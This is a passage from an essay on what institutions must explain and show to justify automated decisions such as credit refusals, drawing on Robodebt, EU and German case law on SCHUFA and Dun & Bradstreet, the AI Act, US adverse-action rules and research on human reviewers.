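She could also present evidence that the model never considered, such as a letter showing that her income fell because of parental leave. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions are the best possible from the evidence available. In practice, the bank has no model that can process every letter, so the applicant has to persuade a person that her letter matters.

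Their other ground for reversing a decision is that equally good models disagree about the person. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong, provided that her details are correct.

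This seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50 percent and can't by itself show that a refusal was probably wrong. It also wouldn't help the woman whose record includes someone else's default, since all 100 models might refuse her over the same false entry.

### When a counterfactual is enough

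Huang and Grote require only that an explanation reveal a serious enough possibility of error to make the institution review its decision, not that it prove the decision wrong. Counterfactuals sometimes meet this standard. For example, a rejected job applicant has good grounds to demand a review if the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same. He has those grounds even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

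Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. People can't change their race or age, so a program designed to give useful advice will leave these out of its counterfactuals. An employer could also choose explanations that make it look good. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

A full check is harder because it has to cover combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With five yes-or-no characteristics that an employer shouldn't use, there are 31 combinations of changes to test, and with six there are 63.

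Counterfactuals can also help someone show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them, but this takes knowledge that most people lack. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument only if he knows how his diet, his thalassemia, iron and fatigue are related.

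### Letting people test the system

If institutions choose unhelpful counterfactuals, an obvious remedy is to let the people affected choose their own. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this, as do Huang and Grote. The woman with the false default might need only one attempt. If she enters her details as she knows them and the model approves her, something in her file must differ from what she entered.

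Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the most detailed proposal. After a harmful decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the system that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. She would have grounds for appeal if the scores differed enough, for example if an alteration moved her across the cutoff or by more than 15 percentile points.

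In an invented case, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring system that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, but wouldn't automatically have to reverse the decision. This seems right, because a graduation year can indicate experience as well as age, and the test alone doesn't show which one affected the score.

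Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 for people who didn't. With such evidence, the success rate was 94 percent whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. All four people who received detailed explanations but no other evidence lost.

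These figures don't show that a right to test would help people win. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely to get access to evidence. Stewart classified all the cases alone and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Those people probably had stronger cases anyway. The number of failures without access also differs between two of the paper's tables. Stewart accepts that the figures are not causal evidence and defends the right on grounds of fair procedure.

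### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Applicants could use a testing system to learn which details to misreport. Stewart relies on the limit of 50 attempts to prevent this, and a bank can also ask for payslips. Huang and Grote also worry that applicants could game the model legally, since people who are already well off may find it easiest to adjust their finances to suit it.

Companies could also cheat by making the system behave better during tests than in real decisions. Stewart compares this to carmakers' fraud in emissions tests and proposes unannounced audits, compulsory records and penalties.

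Secrecy is harder to reconcile with testing. With enough answers, an outsider might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but also makes it easier to miss a problem. For instance, fifty attempts aren't enough to check all 63 combinations of six characteristics, even if the applicant knows to check them all.

Most applicants won't know what to test. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests that run automatically on request, while Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, want case workers to help applicants. This help costs money, though few people may use it. American consumers file about eight million disputes a year over their credit records, which Stewart puts at 4 percent of people with active credit.

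Some philosophers reject a general right to explanation. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and colleagues argue that requiring explanations to be both true and checkable makes decisions less accurate when the right criteria aren't known in advance. They conclude that people's interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right by itself, although fairness, legality or trust may still require explanations in particular cases.

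This objection gives some reason not to make a bank use a simpler model, but no reason to keep an applicant from seeing her own file. Showing her the file doesn't limit how the model uses the facts, and it gives the bank a chance to correct any that are wrong. But as Vredenburgh points out, an applicant can't use an explanation to overturn a decision if she has no way to appeal, so she would still need someone at the bank with the power to remove the default and run her application again.

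## What must an institution show to justify an automated decision?

A bank can explain perfectly why it refused an applicant and still have been wrong to refuse her. An explanation shows how the bank got from her details to its decision. If the default on her file belongs to someone else, a faithful explanation of her score just describes how the bank made its mistake. To justify the decision, the bank has to show that it was entitled to decide in this way and had good reason to expect the right result.

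### A simple formula that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare program in Vredenburgh's example, caused harm using simple arithmetic, whereas most worries about automated decisions concern models that nobody can follow. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as their earnings for each one, but benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

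Suppose, with invented rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman has no work from July to December and correctly claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight until the end of June, or $26,000 in all. The program averages this over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. It calculates that her benefit should have been $400 lower in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and bills her for $5,200 that she does not owe.

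The formula was a fully interpretable model. An official could have given her a completely faithful one-sentence explanation of it, but that wouldn't have justified the debt, because an average for the year is not evidence of what she earned in October.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, called it "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

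Appeals helped only the people who brought them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. An agency can cancel the debts of people who win their appeals and still use the same method to bill people who don't appeal.

Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations address this, and none of these depends on how complicated the program is. One would have the agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. Others would have a new scheme's budget proposal state whether the scheme needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees with the advice. Lawyers should also finish draft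 advice within three months or record why the agency doesn't need a final version.

### When is a decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

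A bank cannot avoid all this simply by having an officer approve each automated decision. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would loosen that reading by letting a bank treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it.

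The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. A bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes that the agency could say it had decided nothing, and that the bank generally didn't have the information.

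In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The evidence was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

This test concerns how officers behave, not whether the bank employs any. To show that its officers really decide, a bank would need records of how often they depart from the score. Even those records could be hard to interpret, since an officer may agree with 97 low scores in 100 because he never looks at the file, or because he looks carefully and finds the scores nearly always reasonable. The bank could find out which by checking what he does with files that contain an obvious mistake.

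The European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber a record €824,990,000 for decisions made by software with no person involved. The software temporarily shut drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and shut them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were shut. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

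The regulator found that making the decisions automatically and telling drivers too little about them were separate violations. If its findings stand, a better explanation would have prevented only the second.

### What the explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Legal scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people do have this right.

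An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court thought this information couldn't be right, since it suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert advised the court that she needed much more to check the calculation, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

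The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people can't understand them. However complex the model is, the agency has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in plain language, so that the person assessed can tell which of their data it used. A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual.

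The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, and some explanations that lenders could send would not be. If a language model writes a letter that presents a helpful factor as a risk, the letter doesn't describe the procedure that the bank used. A correct counterfactual could meet the requirement, yet the woman whose data include somebody else's default might learn from it only that she should earn €4,000 more. The judgment addresses her problem through a separate right in the same article, the right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. She needs both the explanation and access to her data, but the access is more useful to her.

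The agency had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. It also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Disclosure to a regulator or court is sensible for tests that an applicant can't run herself. A court's expert can examine the weights without publishing them, although someone has to bring a case first.

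*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common explanation methods satisfy lawyers. The researchers showed legal experts SHAP values and contrastive explanations for a refusal of credit. Contrastive explanations compare an applicant with similar people who got a different answer. The study collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, but ordinary applicants would probably find the same explanations no easier, since they have less practice reading legal notices.

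### The German ruling of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on how much SCHUFA has to explain. Four people had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters included the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year, the estimated chance that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how the scoring method worked. A court in Dresden had largely agreed with them, but the Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back.

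The written reasons for the ruling are less favourable to SCHUFA than its claim of victory suggested. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret. But the judges doubted whether the right to this explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately.

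An applicant who has never seen the bank's files would struggle to prove that the score decided her case, so the court made this easier for her. If SCHUFA sends the bank a score and the bank refuses her shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the cause. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this presumption and compares it to lightning and thunder. But she objects that people get the detailed explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat.

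The objection is strongest for people who want to question the criteria. Someone who thinks frequent moves shouldn't count against her can't find out how heavily they count until she is refused. The objection is weaker for plain errors in the record, because the right to see one's own data doesn't depend on having been harmed. The woman with the false default could ask for her file before she applies.

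### New rules for decisions that involve people

The GDPR's right to an explanation has a large gap because it covers only automated decisions. Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), reproduced by Lawplayer, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. This includes the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, to give her own view, and to ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the rule covers assessments that are only partly automated, a bank can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer was also involved. According to the European Parliament's summary, the assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about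 income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks are not an acceptable outside source.

Germany's version and a new German provision on scoring took effect on the same day, as the Hamburg finance institute iff (2026) had said they would. But the directive has its own gap, because it excludes loans secured by a mortgage. It wouldn't cover a homeowner like applicant 1272, whose loan is secured on her house.

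The second law is the AI Act, which classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role such a system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere. She claims the explanation from the organisation that used the system, which here is the bank rather than the vendor.

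The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal kept Article 86's date but would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so lawyers could dispute what the right covers in the meantime. If the right did cover these systems from August 2026, an applicant could ask the bank to explain a system before the Act required the bank to test it properly. That order seems wrong, because an explanation of an untested system is the kind most likely to reassure people without good reason.

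Outside the EU, the rules are moving in different directions. According to Rijo's explainer, the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. California's new rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has long required lenders to give reasons for their decisions, whether a person or a program made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

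But the stated reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. It also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed, and the two methods can produce different reasons.

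| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 (10 more than hers) | 22 (7 more) |
| Average of those who only just passed | 22 (2 more) | 25 (10 more) |

The main reason is her income under the first comparison and her credit history under the second. Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but she might respond to each quite differently.

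In guidance published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, told lenders that using complex algorithms doesn't exempt them. If they can't identify the specific reasons for a decision, they can't use the model, and ticking the nearest box on a sample form doesn't meet the duty. The agency has since retreated from guidance in general, withdrawing 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. But without guidance, lenders lose a clear warning about how the agency will apply that duty to a neural network.

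A refused applicant in the United States can also get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute errors in it. This would help the woman with the false default at least as much as the reasons would. These laws give her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal, and the European rules are stronger on this point.

### What the bank needs besides explanations

A bank could satisfy all these disclosure rules with a model that performs badly. To justify its decisions, the bank must also show that the system is lawful, that it works on the people it is used to assess, and that someone will remedy its failures.

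| What the bank has to show | Evidence it could offer |
|---|---|
| A lawful purpose and method | Finished legal advice on this use of these data, dated before the launch |
| Validation on its own population | Error rates for its own recent applicants, overall and by group |
| Monitoring | Regular comparisons of predictions with repayments, and a limit at which it stops using the model |
| Independent audits | Reports by outsiders who have had access to the rules, the data and the model |
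| Effective appeal | A reviewer who can correct the file and reverse the refusal, with records of how often this happens |
| Someone who answers for errors | A named manager with the authority to switch the model off |

The Epic sepsis model showed why a developer's accuracy figures can't replace validation on an institution's own population. A much easier test would have exposed Robodebt's errors. The department could have taken a few hundred debts calculated by averaging income, asked for the payslips, and counted how many debts were real. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind measures like Robodebt so that the finance department can test them.

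The Commission also recommended that governments publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that an official body have the power to audit both the technical side and the effects on people. If the formula had been published, any tax lawyer could have spotted the problem with averaging. But a tax lawyer could learn nothing from a neural network's parameters, so a complex model needs an auditor who can run it.

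Appeals can help an institution monitor its decisions, but they undercount mistakes. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people in a year, 200 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 of the refusals. The bank can't infer that 40 percent of its refusals are wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. To estimate how many mistakes the appeals missed, it could have reviewers check a random sample of 200 of the other 9,800 files. If ten of those files, or 5 percent, contained wrong facts that should have changed the outcome, the bank could expect about 490 such mistakes among the people who didn't appeal, about six times as many as the appeals uncovered.

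An appeal must also be decided in time to help. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency generally pause debt recovery while someone disputes the debt, because a person who has to pay first may run out of money before she wins. A lender can't pause a refusal, but it can decide an appeal before the seller of the house finds another buyer.

An institution must name a person who is responsible for the decision, because organisations in a chain can easily blame one another. Before the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency and the bank each blamed the other. The named person must be able to say who tested the model and what the testers found, but doesn't need to understand every parameter. That person must also stand to lose something for continuing to use the model after learning that it was faulty.

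### Do human reviewers correct the errors?

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often introduce inconsistencies or biases of their own. The loan experiment is consistent with his conclusion, since explanations made people less likely to keep their own correct answers.

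Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can cause harm as well as fail to work. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm and defend it by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker rather than on the officials who bought the system.

Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the program alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation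 rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

These workers had information that the program lacked, including what the caller had said. This fits the finding that people catch mistakes when they can easily check the advice. A loan officer who sees only the score and the network's own inputs has much less to check the score against.

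Reviewers can also accept advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In one experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. The effect didn't appear among 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. If so, they may become less careful as memories of the scandal fade.

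Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then get public approval. This is a better rule than banning automated advice or assuming that a reviewer makes it safe. A bank could produce some of the evidence cheaply by planting 50 files with known errors among its reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch ten, the bank knows that they miss four out of five such errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the bank would have to make sure that the test harmed no actual applicants.

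### When accountability displaces judgement

A long list of duties can also do harm. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that systems meant to make professionals accountable can stop them from doing their work well. Teachers, doctors and police officers were spending more and more time meeting targets and recording that they had met them. The people who set the targets often chose things that were easy to measure, which gave professionals a reason to pursue the measure instead of its purpose.

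A bank could easily repeat this with its reviewers. If it judges them by the number of appeals they close within two days, they will avoid ringing employers. If an auditor expects them to prove their independence by reversing 5 percent of refusals, they will find that many to reverse, perhaps the easiest. If every file must contain a written reason, they may write the same paragraph in each one. The bank would have more documents to show a regulator, but the woman with the parental-leave letter would be less likely to have it read.

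Robodebt is a difficult case for anyone who takes O'Neill's point as a reason to demand less accountability, because its officials mainly needed more, particularly from lawyers and courts. But it also illustrates her point, since officials pursued a measurable quantity, money recovered, and lost sight of whether people owed it. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to consult front-line staff genuinely when designing new programs and to give them a way to report problems to managers.

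Under O'Neill's alternative, which she called intelligent accountability, institutions have some room to govern themselves, and independent people with enough time and experience judge the quality of their work. At the bank, an experienced outside credit analyst could read 50 refusals in full, speak to some of the applicants, and write down which decisions she would have made differently and why. This costs more per file than counting closed appeals, and two analysts may disagree, but it is more likely to turn up the false default.
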